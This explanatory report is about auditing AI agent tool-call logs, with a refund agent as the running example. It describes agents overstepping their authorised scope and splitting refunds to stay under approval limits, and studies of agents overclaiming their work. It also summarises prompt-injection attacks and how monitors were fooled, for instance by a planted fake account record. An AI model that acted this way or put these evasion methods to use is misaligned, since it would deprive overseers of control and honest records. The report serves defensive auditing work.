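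Anchoring 100,000 records in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both estimates combine the amount of computation measured on a test network with assumed prices. The retailer would pay about $1.40 a week to anchor its 60,000 weekly records on the cheaper network. A batch would fill every 17 minutes on average, and at most 100 records would be exposed to undetected alteration at a time, or more if publishing the root were delayed. Batches of ten would cut the interval to under two minutes for about $14 a week.

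### Blockchain or independent timestamp

A timestamp authority is a simpler way to anchor a log. The retailer sends the authority the latest fingerprint and receives a signed statement that it existed at that time, in a format defined by the internet standard RFC 3161. A blockchain entry proves essentially the same thing. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared the two in principle but did not test a version that used a timestamp authority, so their results do not show that a blockchain detects more. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. For partners who have already agreed on an auditor, they say a timestamp authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler.

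A blockchain could help if two companies' agents deal with each other and the companies never agreed on whose timestamps to trust. A blockchain also makes keeping two versions of the log harder. The retailer could get timestamps for two versions of the same hour and later show only the convenient one, because nobody else sees the timestamps. On the blockchain both would be public, and Agent Flight Recorder treats the earlier one as valid. But this works only if everyone knows which blockchain account belongs to the retailer. Otherwise, the retailer could publish the second version from another account. The retailer could get much the same protection without a blockchain by sending each timestamped fingerprint to its auditor immediately.

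In the EU, timestamps may also carry more legal weight. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a signed log for agents, notes that EU law presumes the integrity of data covered by a qualified timestamp, one issued by a provider that meets the eIDAS regulation's requirements. A retailer with an appointed auditor therefore gains little from a blockchain.

With either method, the auditor should look for irregular gaps between anchors, because an operator who delays an anchor has more time to alter records. The retailer also has to keep the records themselves. If it loses them, the anchored fingerprint still proves that a log existed but cannot restore its contents.

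### Deleting personal data from a protected log

A customer can ask the retailer to erase her personal data under Article 17 of the GDPR. The right has exceptions, for instance where the retailer needs the data for a legal claim or must keep them under another law. If no exception applies, the retailer has to delete her data from a log designed to expose every deletion. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but do not resolve it.

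The usual remedy is to keep personal data out of the chain. Sharif's format, for example, stores only fingerprints of tool arguments there. The retailer can then delete the separately stored details without breaking the chain, but an auditor can no longer tell whether the refund rule was followed. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) describes a design of this kind but leaves open whether it satisfies the law in each country.

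The fingerprint can also reveal the data. Sharif's draft claims that nobody can recover the original content from a fingerprint, but this is true only of content that is hard to guess. If a fingerprint covers only a refund amount of up to €1,000, a computer can try all 100,000 possible amounts in under a second. Anyone with the customer list can test every email address on it in the same way. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed fingerprints for sensitive identifiers, which prevent anyone without the key from guessing like this.

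If personal data are already in the chain, Sharif's format replaces the record with a "tombstone", which records when and why the retailer deleted the content. The fingerprint stored in the next record no longer matches the replaced record, so the tombstone also contains the original fingerprint, and verifiers accept the break. An employee who can write tombstones could use one to hide the second €130 refund, so the auditor should match every tombstone to a deletion request in another system and to the person who approved it.

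Another remedy is to encrypt each record's content and destroy the key. Agent Flight Recorder computes each record's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret. Deleting only the record's key achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can compute it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say the retailer must destroy or re-encrypt the batch key. The same applies to the master secret, which could regenerate the batch key, and to any backups of these keys. The retailer must also keep the other 99 records in the batch readable. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR.

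A fourth method uses a chameleon hash. *Redactable Blockchains* (2025) explains that someone with a secret key can change a record without changing its hash, so the chain remains valid. This suits lawful deletion, but it also lets the key holder make the undetected changes that the chain was meant to prevent. If the retailer holds the key, the auditor cannot treat a valid chain as evidence that the retailer's own staff have not altered the records.

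Logging less data, setting fixed deletion dates and restricting access each avoid part of the problem. Agent Flight Recorder's separate keys help restrict access, because an auditor investigating three refunds can receive the keys to those three records only. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) warns that logging is itself a use of personal data under the GDPR, and reports that in 2022 Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for storing too much information about deletion requests in its logs. A tombstone should therefore identify the request by a number, not by the customer's name.

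## Finding unapproved tool calls

Once the auditor knows how far she can trust the log, she applies the retailer's rules to it herself, before looking at any alerts, so that the retailer's monitor doesn't influence her. She then compares the violations she found with the alerts, which can reveal violations that never raised one. This is re-performance, the strongest of the PCAOB's four kinds of test.

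### Six records from the refund agent

For each record, the auditor finds the version of the approved baseline in force at the time and checks the call against every rule that applies. She then marks the call as compliant, in violation or undecidable. The limit for refunds on one order without approval was €300 until 11 May 2026 and has been €200 since. The table gives the rule that settles each case.

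| Record | Time | Call | Outcome | Rule in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 May, 10:20 | Refund €260, order 3107 | Paid, no approval | Approval above €300 per order | Compliant |
| 2 | 8 September, 14:05 | Refund €260, order 5512 (coffee machine) | Refused, no approval | Approval above €200 per order | Violation, blocked |
| 3 | 8 September, 14:06 | Refund €130, order 5512 | Paid, no approval | Approval above €200 per order | Compliant: total €130 |
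| 4 | 8 September, 14:07 | Refund €130, order 5512 | Paid, no approval | Approval above €200 per order | Violation: total €260 |
| 5 | 9 September, 11:30 | Refund €240, order 5540 | Paid, citing approval 88 | Approval above €200 per order | Undecidable: no record of approval 88 |
| 6 | 9 September, 16:10 | Gift voucher €40, order 5561 | Issued | Four approved tools | Violation: tool not approved |

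Record 1 complied because the old limit still applied. Record 2 needs a separate test because the approval rule adds up only paid refunds, and the tool refused this one. A program that followed the rule literally would skip it, so the auditor also calculates what the order's refund total would have been if the call had gone through. She lists refused calls separately from those that cost the retailer money.

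Record 3 is a retry after a refusal. She cannot report it as a violation, because it stays within the limit and the retailer has no rule against asking for a smaller amount the second time. There may also be an innocent explanation, since the customer might have agreed to a partial refund. But she can search the log for smaller refunds that follow a refusal on the same order and investigate each one. Record 4 brings the total to €260, which breaks the rule even though neither payment exceeds €200.

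For record 5, she looks for approval 88 in the system that supervisors use to approve refunds. If the approval covers at least €240 on this order and came before the payment, the call complied. If the system keeps every approval but has no approval 88, the call was a violation.

Next she checks the alerts. Suppose the retailer's monitor flags refused calls and single payments above the limit in force at the time, so it raised alerts on records 2 and 5 only. It missed records 4 and 6 because of two faults in its design. It checks each payment separately, so it could not have found the split refund, and it has no list of approved tools, so it did not flag the voucher. If an alert pointed to a record that she had found compliant, she would recheck her own rule first. She also needs the version of the monitor that ran on 8 September, because a rule added later could not have raised an alert that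 day.

The auditor must check that her copy of the log includes blocked calls. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps two logs of every run. One contains only the events that the monitor allowed, and the other contains every event with the monitor's decision. Record 2 would be missing from the first log because the call was blocked.

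The auditor should also write her rules from the text of the baseline rather than copy the monitor's code. Kahani and colleagues also wrote their policy in Rego, a language for policy rules, so that an outsider could run it on stored records with standard software. The two versions gave the same verdicts on all 720 test runs. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) reports similar agreement between two separately written programs, but points out that this agreement tests only the code, because both programs used the same interpretation of the rules. If the retailer and the auditor both wrongly assume that the limit excludes refunds made by hand, their programs will give the same wrong verdicts.

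### Inputs, outputs and failures of three kinds of check

The auditor can use three kinds of check to look for violations, and so can the retailer's monitor.

| Check | Input | Output | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on a single call | The call's tool and arguments | Pass or fail | Misses violations that involve several calls; flags harmless text that resembles an attack |
| Rule on a sequence | All records of a task or order, with approvals and times | Pass, fail or undecidable | Gives wrong verdicts if events are missing, mislabelled or forged |
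| Model that judges the call against the task | The user's request, earlier calls, the call itself and written criteria | A verdict, usually with a reason | Misreads what the user allowed; may change its verdict when asked again |

### Fixed rules on single calls

A list of approved tools is enough to find the gift voucher in record 6. Such rules take little compute, give the same result every time, and can run before the call is made.

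*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that checks each tool call before it runs. The program first extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including text in deeply nested data. It then compares this text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as a command to delete a database table hidden inside an ordinary query. Finally, it applies the organisation's own policies. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, who has five minutes to decide.

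In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a collection that Yuan and colleagues put together. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, far less than the model usually takes to respond.

A test on 48 attacks can show that the patterns work as intended, but not what share of real attacks Aegis would stop, because the attacks and the patterns are both based on known techniques. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. The collection also has very few attacks in some categories. Only two send data to outsiders, compared with 11 that contain hidden database commands, and the breakdown lists none that leak personal data, although Aegis has a pattern for such leaks.

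The false positive rate depends just as heavily on the choice of calls. All six false positives were legitimate database queries containing the word "OR", which also appears in a common attack. The rate could be far above 1.2% for an agent that writes many such queries and close to zero for one that never does.

Aegis would probably not stop the split refund. A €130 refund contains no suspicious text, and a policy that capped each payment at €200 would let both refunds through. Yuan and colleagues also say that Aegis does not protect against calls made outside the software it monitors, so the auditor still has to reconcile the log with the payment provider's list. She can also run the collection of attacks on a test copy of the retailer's system to check that the patterns are switched on.

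### Rules on sequences

A check can find record 4 only if it keeps track of record 3. Kahani and colleagues tested how much tracking earlier events matters, using a shop agent that issues refunds and sends emails. One rule, based on the GDPR, forbids marketing emails unless the customer has consented. The test used messages designed to get round this rule, for instance by claiming that the customer had consented the day before. Two filters that examined one event at a time let through at least 98% of these attempts. The sequence rule, which also checked earlier events, stopped them all because it accepted consent only from the shop's consent system and ignored claims in the messages. A refund rule should likewise ignore a customer's claim that "your supervisor has already agreed".

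That perfect result depended on perfect labels for the kinds of personal data in each event. In practice, a program has to work out these labels from the text. When Kahani and colleagues removed 10% of the labels at random, the monitor missed up to 12% of the violations in a category. When they removed 50%, it missed up to 60%. An auditor who relies on such labels should compare a sample of them with the original text.

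An attacker can also forge the history that a sequence rule depends on. Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs in which a banking agent makes the same three calls: read the inbox, list past transactions, and send money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier listed in the past transactions, while in the other it goes to an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. A rule based only on the type of call can't be used to distinguish these runs.

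They therefore tested a rule that flags a payment only if the recipient has not appeared earlier in the account's data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, though these figures are rough because there were only 25 harmless runs. Detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. They then planted a single line, formatted like an account record, that named the attacker as a known recipient. This made 94% of the 403 flagged attacks pass.

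The remedy was to accept a recipient only from the response to a lookup that the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and the detection rate stayed the same. The retailer's rule that the agent must look up an order before issuing a refund needs the same protection. Otherwise, a customer could get around it by pasting a fake lookup result into her complaint. An attacker who can tamper with the lookup tool could still defeat the rule.

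Sequence rules can reveal violations even in runs that look successful. Huang applied 20 rules to 456 published runs of a telecom customer-service agent. The benchmark that produced the runs had scored 231 as failures. Leaving out one rule on message format, Huang found violations in 338 runs, 160 of which the benchmark had scored as successes. One rule forbids restoring a phone line once the records show that its contract has ended. This situation arose in 32 runs, and the agent restored the line in 30. The benchmark counted 22 of those 30 as successes because it scored only the outcome.

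The agent can also follow every rule and still act against what it has found. In another of these runs, it looked up a customer's data allowance twice, found plenty left and told him so. It then sold him an extra gigabyte for $2. It had checked his usage and the price beforehand, as the rules required, but no rule required it to act on the result. Huang applied the rules and three other methods, which left 49 runs unflagged, but warns that this does not show that those runs complied.

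Unlike a monitor that blocks calls, an auditor can see the finished task, so she can notice what the agent left out, such as telling the customer that her refund was refused. Blocking calls cannot make the agent do what it has omitted. These omissions may be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark for coding agents on which unfulfilled duties outnumbered forbidden actions.

### Models that judge a call against the task

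Whether a tool call is a violation can depend on what the user wanted or what the tool is for. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a second model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own comments or the tools' results. The agent's comments therefore cannot influence its decision, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach it. However, it also cannot check whether the agent found an account number in a record or made it up.

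The check has two stages. A quick first pass gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model then reasons about the call at length. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the second stage reduced the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The retailer could have the same problem if a supervisor writes "sort this customer out" and the model treats this as approval for a €260 refund.

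An auditor might prefer to use the first stage alone, because no user is waiting and a missed violation matters more to her than a false alarm. But she would have much more to review. At Anthropic's rates, 12,610 harmless refund calls in a week would produce about 1,070 false flags from the first stage alone, compared with about 50 from both stages together. She could limit the first stage to a sample, or to refunds that follow a refusal.

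Anthropic also limits retries. After a block, the agent may look for a safer way to do the task. If it is blocked three times in a row or 20 times in one session, the system brings in a person, or ends the session if no user is present. The coffee machine agent would have stayed below both limits, because it found another way after one refusal.

### The least-privilege audit

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) combines all three kinds of check. "Least privilege" means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. The audit has four steps.

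1. Before the agent reads anything, a model turns the user's request and the list of available tools into a plan, called an intent graph. Each point in the graph is a goal, with the tools allowed for it and any limits on their arguments. Links between the points show which goals must come first. This takes a median of 3.6 seconds, once per task.
2. Ordinary code compares each tool call with the plan. It blocks a call if the tool is missing from the plan or if an earlier goal is incomplete, and flags it if the arguments are outside the limits. The median time is 5.7 microseconds per call.
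3. Calls that only read the user's own data skip the comparison. Fetching a web page doesn't qualify, because a web address can carry data out.
4. A reasoning model looks again at the calls that the code has flagged or blocked, and may release them. It sees the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool results. This takes a median of about 3.6 seconds per call. If the model returns an error, the flag stays.

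For example, a user asks who else is coming to a networking event. The event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an attacker. The plan allows only calendar and contact lookups, so the code blocks the email. The model wrote the plan before the agent opened the event, so the hidden instruction could not change the plan.

Shavit tested the audit on stored logs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers use hidden instructions to try to take over an agent. The logs came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The results below cover 76 tasks not used in the design and are averaged over three plans per task. An attack counts as successful if it worked on the undefended agent and the audit would not have flagged its first harmful call.

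| Version, before the reasoning model | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks flagged or blocked | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.7% | n/a | n/a |
| List of allowed tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| List of allowed tools, reads exempt | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| List and argument limits, reads exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| List, argument limits and order, reads exempt | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |
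| List, argument limits and order, no exemption | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The simple list of tools provides most of the protection. Exempting reads does not reduce security at the harmful step and avoids blocking many harmless tasks. Checking the order of calls stops a few more attacks but blocks many more harmless tasks, because agents often do legitimate work in an unexpected order.

The test of the reasoning model used only one plan per task, so its starting figures differ slightly. In the version with argument limits and exempt reads, the model reduced the share of harmless tasks flagged from 27.6% to 21.1%. It released 7 of 28 flagged harmless calls and none of 226 flagged harmful ones, which is consistent with a true release rate of up to 1.7% for harmful calls. In the full version without exempt reads, it released 1 of 238 harmful calls, an email search that the user's own request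 might also have required.

Even after this, the audit flags about one harmless task in five. The agent completed 67.1% of the harmless tasks without any defence. Shavit estimates that with argument limits and exempt reads, but without the reasoning model, the agent would complete 61.4% if only blocked calls made a task fail, and 48.7% if flagged calls did too.

AgentDojo's built-in filter, a much simpler defence, does nearly as well. A model picks the relevant tools before the task begins, and nothing checks the calls after that. With this filter, 6.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 69.7% of the harmless tasks. Shavit does not claim to beat this filter. The comparison is rough because the filter's figures come from live runs, in which the agent could adapt to having fewer tools. A replay of old logs cannot show whether a blocked agent would find another way to do harm or finish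 its task. Shavit also tested a newer model live, but the model resisted all 20 attacks without any defence, so the results apply to agents that are easier to fool.

A more basic limitation for the retailer is that the audit treats the user's request as trustworthy, and the refund agent takes its requests from customers. If a customer asked for two payments of €130, the plan might well include them. Even if she did not, record 4 could pass, because the plans in these tests let the agent repeat any step. Shavit also simulated another person taking over a session, and the audit detected this no better than chance because the new person's requests led to new plans. The audit can help the retailer find calls unrelated to a complaint, but it cannot replace the €200 rule.

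### When a model's verdict counts as evidence

Suppose a model examines the €40 refund for the working kettle and concludes that it was a payment for removing a bad review. The auditor should require the model to name the records behind this conclusion, in this case the customer's offer to delete the review and the refund that followed. She reads both and separately checks that neither the warehouse nor the complaints system has a report of a fault. If the records support the conclusion, she uses them as her evidence, rather than the model's verdict. If the model names no records, she should treat its verdict as a lead at most.

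The auditor also has to keep enough information for someone else to repeat the check. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which describes a test tool for agents, recommends recording the model's version, its instructions, the criteria, the settings and the full response. Shah and Kathrotia mention a design that relies less on the model's judgement. The model only extracts facts, such as the reason a customer gave for wanting a refund, and a fixed rule then determines whether that reason is acceptable. The auditor can compare the extracted fact with the customer's message.

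Even a fixed version of a model can give different verdicts on the same input. In an experiment in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a model compared each of 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times, with identical inputs and the randomness setting at zero. Its verdicts varied on 10 of the pairs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a model judged whether agents had exaggerated how much work they had done, and it gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of 774 cases. The tasks were different, so these figures do not show which model is more reliable. The auditor can have the model judge each important case several times and have a person decide the cases in which its verdicts differ.

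Repeating a check does not reveal an error that the model makes every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates random variation from bias, sensitivity to the wording of the instructions, and disagreement between models. Asking a second model can expose some of these problems, but *Transect* (2026) warns that models can share errors, so their agreement does not prove that a verdict is right.

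People therefore have to judge a sample of calls themselves, including calls that the judging model passed, and should do so before seeing its verdicts. The sample must come from the agent version under audit. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that even when the judging model stayed the same, its errors changed with the version of the agent it judged. The judging model accepted faulty work from coding agents more often as the agents became more capable. If the retailer replaces the model behind its refund agent in June, a sample from March no longer shows how accurate the verdicts are.

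Human reviewers can miss more dangerous actions than automated checks do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company was testing its own product, and the testers were clicking through requests during other work, whereas auditors set time aside to examine records. The decline over a session is still a good reason to give reviewers small batches and to mix in some known violations.

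If the records do not show whether the kettle refund broke the rule, or if reviewers cannot agree, the auditor reports it as unresolved, even if the model passed it.

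## Detecting drift in behaviour

An agent's behaviour can change without any call breaking a rule. Suppose the refund agent used to ask customers for a photo of the damage and now refunds them straight away. If every refund is below €200 and answers a genuine complaint, the agent still follows the approved baseline, but the retailer is paying refunds on weaker evidence. To find a change like this, the auditor has to compare the agent's behaviour between periods.

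### What people mean by drift

Behaviour drift is a change over time in how an agent acts on comparable tasks, measured against a reference period. Authorisation drift occurs when an agent moves beyond its permitted scope during a single task. Researchers also use "drift" for cases where text stored in an agent's memory alters its actions. This may happen gradually over weeks or in a single call outside the permitted scope.

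An agent can drift from its permitted scope without drifting from its past behaviour, or the reverse. If it has looked up other customers' orders in one complaint out of twenty since its first day, it regularly exceeds its scope, but its weekly statistics stay the same. If it stops asking for photos, the statistics may change even though no rule forbids this. Neither a flat drift chart nor a jump in it is therefore enough to show whether the agent is following its rules. Growth in an agent's permissions is a separate matter because it changes what the agent is allowed to do, not necessarily what it does.

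### Causes

A change to the underlying model is hard to notice from outside. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several kinds of change, including fine-tuning (further training on new examples), quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money) and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). A retailer that rents its model may not hear about any of them.

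Such changes seem to be fairly common. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models, hourly for more than four months. They requested a single token from each model and compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible tokens. They found 36 likely changes, or between 0.8 and 2.2 a year for each endpoint, at six of the ten providers. The test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so some of these changes may have made no difference to users.

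The system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, can also change without approval. Chauvin and colleagues cite three 2025 incidents in which a modified prompt reached users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Tools can change while their version numbers stay the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to tool services over 77 days. The distance between one tool's answers and its original ones rose from 0.10 after a day to the maximum of 1.00 after 55 days, although its pinned version showed no change. If the retailer's policy search began to return different passages, the agent might grant different refunds even if nobody had changed it.

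Finally, the agent's work changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifts in prompts and user populations among the reasons to monitor models after release. A faulty batch of coffee machines would bring the retailer more complaints and so more refunds, even if the agent handled each complaint as before. The auditor has to separate this cause from the others before she can say the agent's conduct has changed.

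### Choosing what to compare

The auditor first chooses a reference period, which should be long enough to include ordinary variation and fall after the last approved change to the agent. The retailer lowered its refund limit on 11 May, so June would be a reasonable choice. She then chooses which features of behaviour to measure.

| Feature | Measure for the refund agent | What a shift could mean |
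|---|---|---|
| Tool mix | Share of calls to each tool | The agent refunds more and checks less |
| Arguments | Distribution of refund amounts | More refunds fall just below €200 |
| Order of calls | Changes needed to turn one sequence of calls into another | The agent pays without searching the policy first |
| Refusals | Share of refund calls that the tool refuses | The agent requests larger refunds, or someone has loosened the check |
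| Retries | Share of refusals followed by a smaller refund on the same order | The agent splits refunds more often |
| Approvals | Share of refunds that a supervisor approved | The agent asks for approval less often |

*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a statistic for each of the first three. A chi-squared test shows whether the mix of tools has changed by more than chance would explain, and KL divergence measures how far the distribution of arguments has shifted. Edit distance compares the order of calls by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. If the agent goes from "lookup, search, refund, email" to "lookup, refund, email", the distance is one.

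A significance test alone is a poor guide in a large log. With 50,000 calls in each period, a rise in refunds from 5.0% to 5.4% of calls would be statistically significant at the 1% level but may be too small to matter. The test also assumes that calls are independent, and calls within one task are not. Answers to several versions of one question are not independent either, so Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, resamples whole questions. The auditor can likewise resample whole tasks.

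### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) measures the size of a shift in shares, and it does not grow just because the log is large. If rᵢ is the share of calls to tool i in the reference period and cᵢ is its share in the current period, then

PSI = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(cᵢ ÷ rᵢ).

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The index is zero if no share has changed.

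Suppose the auditor counts only lookups, searches and refunds, and compares June with September.

| Tool | June | September | Difference | ln(September ÷ June) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 70% | 60% | −0.10 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
| Search | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund | 5% | 15% | +0.10 | 1.099 | 0.110 |
| Total | | | | | 0.125 |

The shares of lookups and refunds each changed by ten percentage points, but refunds contribute about seven times as much to the index because their share tripled. This weighting suits an auditor, who cares more about a rare, costly call becoming common than about small changes in routine lookups.

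Credit analysts commonly treat an index value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift, but these conventions have no particular meaning for agents. The retailer's own data provides a better threshold. The auditor can take twelve ordinary weeks and calculate the index for each of the 66 possible pairs. If the highest value is 0.02, then 0.125 is far outside normal variation.

The index cannot be calculated when a tool had no calls in the reference period. A developer added the gift-voucher tool in July, so its share in June was zero and its term would be infinite. Analysts often replace the zero with a small number, but the first call to a new tool should raise a separate alert.

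### A shift without a change in conduct

An index of 0.125 does not on its own show that the agent behaves differently. Some messages to the retailer are complaints, and others are enquiries, for example about a delivery date. Suppose the agent used its tools as follows in both June and September.

| Tool | Enquiries | Complaints | All calls in June | All calls in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
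| Lookup | 73% | 43% | 70% | 60% |
| Search | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Refund | 2% | 32% | 5% | 15% |

The first two columns are the same in both months, and only the workload differs. If complaints account for a share w of all calls, refunds make up 2% × (1 − w) + 32% × w. In June, w was 10%, which gives 5%. In September it was about 43%, which gives 15%. The index is 0.125 over all calls but exactly zero within each type of task.

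A change in the mix of tasks can also hide drift. If complaints fell while the agent granted refunds more readily for each one, the overall share of refunds might not change. Auditors therefore need to compare behaviour within each type of task, or on a fixed set of tasks that they replay.

The label for the type of task should come from somewhere other than the agent, such as the form the customer chose on the website. If the agent assigns the labels itself and starts to label some enquiries as complaints, the comparison will be distorted. If the log contains no labels, the auditor can sort a sample of messages by hand.

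### Catching slow changes

A weekly index can miss a small change that persists. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses until they become noticeable. If xₜ is the measured value in week t and μ is its average in the reference period, the chart plots

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k),

starting from S₀ = 0, and gives an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k absorbs ordinary variation and is usually half the smallest shift worth detecting. The formula detects only rises, so the auditor needs a second chart for falls.

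In this example, x is refunds as a percentage of calls on complaints, μ is 32, k is 1 and h is 5.

| Week | Refund share | Excess over 33% | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 35% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 34% | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 35% | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 36% | 3 | 8 |

The alarm comes in week 6. If lookups fell by the same four points, the stability index for that week would be only about 0.009, and few analysts would investigate further.

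The choice of h is a compromise between limiting false alarms and detecting drift quickly. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* explains that this kind of monitoring tries to do both. A retailer that follows six features for two types of task runs twelve tests a week. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the retailer should expect about one false alarm every eight weeks.

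Combining all the features into one score would produce fewer alarms but could hide a real change. *Agent Drift* combines twelve measures in this way. Kaplan tried an overall score across seven kinds of model behaviour, and the score did not change even though two of the seven had clearly shifted. The auditor should therefore ask for a separate chart for each feature.

### Replaying a fixed set of tasks

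Replaying the same tasks removes the effect of the workload. The retailer could keep 400 past messages and run them through each new version of the agent on a test system, where no money moves. *RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure for this,

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for task x. For the refund agent, the outcome could be a refund, a refusal, a request for approval or an answer without payment. If 14 of the 400 outcomes differ between versions, D is 3.5%.

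Some of these 14 differences may be chance, since a model can respond differently to the same message. Kaplan therefore begins with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. He cites a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which two samples from the same version differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. If two samples from the retailer's old version differ on 12 of the 400 messages, 14 differences between versions are close to what chance alone would produce. The retailer has to run this test before its provider withdraws the old model.

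Even then, somebody should read the 14 cases. If 13 of them changed from requesting approval to paying without it, the direction of the change is worrying whatever the total. *RADE* also warns that D misses changes within one type of outcome. The agent could refund €90 where it used to refund €40, and D would count both as refunds.

A result of "no change" also needs an upper bound. If none of 400 independent outcomes differs, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. Kaplan also created drift of known strength to find the smallest shift that a test can detect. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all.

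One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as that share grew. Operators sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model that passed its tests could behave differently after such a change. The retailer should record the reasoning setting with every replay, and test with reasoning both on and off if it might change the setting. Kaplan studied chat answers from small models he had deliberately altered, so his results show that reasoning can hide drift, but not how often it does so in working agents.

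An agent may behave differently in a replay if it can tell that it is being tested, and replays don't include new kinds of messages. The auditor therefore needs the live statistics as well.

### Drift within a single task

The auditor measures authorisation drift by comparing the agent's calls with the scope of the task instead of with last month's calls. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines the start of this drift as the step from which the agent's actions no longer match any valid way of doing the task. It allows for several valid ways because good runs may take their steps in different orders. An auditor who compared every run with a single reference run would flag many harmless ones.

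El Hamraoui and colleagues also separate drift that only reads data from drift that changes something. If the refund agent looks up a neighbour's orders, the task can be restarted with nothing to undo, though the agent has seen private data. If it pays a second €130 refund, restarting it will not bring the money back. Their recovery system hands a case to a person as soon as the agent has changed anything after drifting. The system relies on another program to suggest where the drift began.

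*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest test of this behaviour among recent studies, the Authorization Drift Benchmark. Each of its 648 simulated tasks has a permitted way to finish and several tempting shortcuts outside the permitted scope. The temptation comes from details in the tools' results, such as a note that calendar invitations are recommended, rather than from an attacker. A program flags a run if any of its calls matches a prepared list of violations, and a separate model judges whether the agent completed the task.

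Cao and colleagues tested 13 models. The table shows seven of them, using the models' ordinary tool-calling functions.

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with a violation | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
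| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that completed more tasks generally committed more violations. The model with the lowest violation rate completed barely a quarter of its tasks, so it may simply have done too little to commit many violations. Splitting the agent into a planner and an executor cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's violation rate from 60.5% to 7.7%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 92.5% to 24.4%. When violations fall, an auditor should check whether the agent is still completing its tasks.

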